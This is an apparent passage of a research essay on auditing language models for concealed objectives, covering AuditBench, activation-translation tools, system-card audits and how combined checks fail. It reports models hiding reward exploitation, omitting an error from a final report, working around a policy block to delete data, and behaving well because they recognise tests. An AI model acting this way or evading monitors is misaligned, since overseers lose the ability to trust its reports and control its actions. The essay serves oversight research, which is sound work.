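In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. This shows that people can uncover a concealed flaw, but four attempts on one model are too few to estimate how often they will. The result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The number of successful teams also doesn't show how much any one tool contributed.

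Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit with different tools. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described a model behaving that way.

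The researchers also trained every model not to confess. They trained half of the models with supervised fine-tuning on answers that revealed nothing, and the other half with KTO, a method that also penalises confessions. The KTO models confessed less often.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its instructions. In most conditions it also had one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and each choice of tool.

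Five of the tools used the model's internals. Three of these were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens (which converts activations from a middle layer into predictions of the next token) and an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations). The other two steered the model by adding a direction to its activations, one to make it more honest and the other to make it more likely to confess. The table compares the average success of these five tools with that of chat alone.

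| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | Almost no change, at about 34% |
| Documents | KTO | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | Success fell by 3.8 points |

Honesty steering pulls these averages down. On the models in the first row, it lowered success by 11 points, so the other four tools must have raised success by about 11 points on average. Across all the models, honesty steering lowered success by 13 points. If it did the same in the KTO rows, the other four tools averaged only about one point below chat alone, which would make them useless on those models rather than harmful.

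The activation oracle and steering towards confession were the best of the five, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens helped little overall. Tools that worked only with text did better. In the best of these, a second language model wrote many openings for the target model to continue, without the usual chat format. This raised success across all models from 35.5% to 58.0%, but the advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and been trained with KTO.

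These tools overlapped considerably in audits of one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Auditors found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone, and in 8 when they also had the sparse autoencoder. They found it in 14 audits with the activation oracle and in 15 with either of two text tools. An auditor who already had one of those three tools would have gained little from the sparse autoencoder.

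Another hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the tools that used internals helped find it, while a tool that had the model write the user's messages succeeded in 15 of 16 audits on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The test prompts probably explain part of this. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle all read activations from 50 generic prompts, which would be unlikely to make the model represent Anthropic's staff. If so, the three tools failed for the same reason, and a fourth tool on the same prompts wouldn't have helped.

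An extra tool can also make an audit worse. When the investigator could read conversations that another auditing agent had collected, it did worse overall, with a success rate of 30.9%. It found models that defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone, but found models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. It relied too heavily on the collected conversations and asked the model fewer questions. The formulas for combining checks assume that each check reaches its own verdict, so running the tools separately and combining the results may work better.

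*AuditBench* didn't test probes fitted to a known flaw, circuit explanations or combinations of internal tools, and nobody trained its models against the internal tools. It found that the usefulness of those tools depended on how hard the models had been trained to pass a different check, in which they were asked to confess. Training on one signal may therefore affect how useful another signal is when kept in reserve, although part of the difference may come from how the investigator used the tools. The models may also have been easier to audit than naturally flawed ones, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave readable traces in the activations.

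### Interpretability in recent system cards

Anthropic's recent audits use a tool that translates activations into sentences, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of the model writes a description of an activation vector, and a second copy rebuilds the vector from that description. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt vector as accurate as possible. This training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true, although they became more informative as it went on.

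During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. Varying the prompts is the more independent check because it doesn't rely on reading activations. In a separate test, AI agents with the tool were better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

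Sparse features have mainly been used to pick out transcripts for closer study. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched training transcripts for unusually strong features and found episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. A feature for guilt and shame was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses of the later Claude Mythos 5 indicated that the model was aware some destructive actions were transgressive while it took them.

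The audit of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 combined several tools. Anthropic's behavioural monitors flagged transcripts, and a Claude-based investigator then read the translated activations for thoughts that the model hadn't expressed. In one task, the model noticed that it was counting an expense twice and wrote that it would mention the overlap. The translated activations at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", though nobody had mentioned a grader, and the final report left out the overlap. In another task, the model worked around a policy block that had stopped it from deleting data. Just before it did so, its translated activations suggested that it believed the user had approved, though the user hadn't.

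These findings help explain behaviour that the monitors caught, but the translated activations weren't a second check for behaviour the monitors missed. Suppose behavioural monitors catch 80% of flaws and an internal tool catches 70%. If both examine every transcript and their misses are independent, together they catch 94%. If the internal tool sees only what the monitors have flagged, the combination catches at most 80%. Using the tools in sequence saves work and can reduce false alarms, but it doesn't catch any of the flaws that the monitors miss.

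The stages of this audit also all rely on Claude models. The investigator is a Claude model, the two halves of the translation tool begin as copies of the model under study, and Claude grouped the findings before people reviewed them. The activations came from an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, so the readings don't directly describe the released version. In its account of the analysis, Anthropic doesn't say whether it kept the readings out of training.

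A company can put such signals under selection pressure without adding them to the loss, by changing the training until a suspicious feature stops appearing. A system card would therefore be more informative if it stated how often the company changed the training in response to these signals, as well as whether the reward included them.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic included in the same card, suggest that several checks could also fail together because a model recognises that it is being tested. When asked to tell records of real use from synthetic copies, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time. The institute said it was unclear whether models can act on such awareness without mentioning it, though there was some evidence that they can. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test can pass both behavioural monitors and deception probes.

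In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to its August risk report for the reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons to think it very unlikely that the models it covers have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the nature of the training it actually used, and its alignment assessment. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each reason alone, so its stronger conclusion depends on the reasons being at least partly independent.

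The grounds probably overlap, because experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the audits of those models were right. If the old and new audits miss the same problems, both grounds are weaker. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Outside testing doesn't necessarily catch what these audits miss. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but it studied the model's effect on AI research and didn't try to assess its alignment.

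### What another check is worth

Running more probes adds very little computation. Ten linear probes with 4,096 weights each need about 80,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an eight-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion. Most of the work is labelling examples, of which ten probes need 5,000 if each learns from a separate set of 500. Circuit explanations take much more work because people have to interpret them, so an auditor should ask what the explanations would catch that the probes miss.

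Refitting one probe after training may take less work than keeping ten. Wehner and Fritz found that refitted probes often detected toxicity about as well as a group of probes, and concluded that such groups are largely unnecessary when refitting is feasible. But when nobody can label the retrained model's responses, probes fitted earlier and kept out of training are more useful because they need no new labels.

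For training, the gain from using several signals depends on how much harder they make it to hide a flaw. Under the easiest-path argument, hiding a flaw from all of them is at least as hard as hiding it from whichever one is hardest to evade. If evading each signal requires a different change, the difficulty adds up, and learning the sound behaviour is more likely to be easier than hiding the flaw. If one change evades them all, the extra signals do not increase the repair share.

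A developer can also train on one signal and keep another for the final audit. In the first section's example, the audit flagged 90 flawed models, and with a repair share of 0.5, 45 of them would still be flawed after retraining. Suppose the second signal normally catches 70% of flawed models. If training on the first signal hasn't changed that rate, the second signal catches about 31 of the 45 and misses 14. If training has lowered the rate to 20%, it catches 9 and misses 36.

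The auditor therefore needs to know how well the second signal works on models that have been trained to pass the first. If the developer retrains the models that the second signal catches until they pass, instead of discarding them, that signal comes under selection pressure too, and the auditor needs a third.
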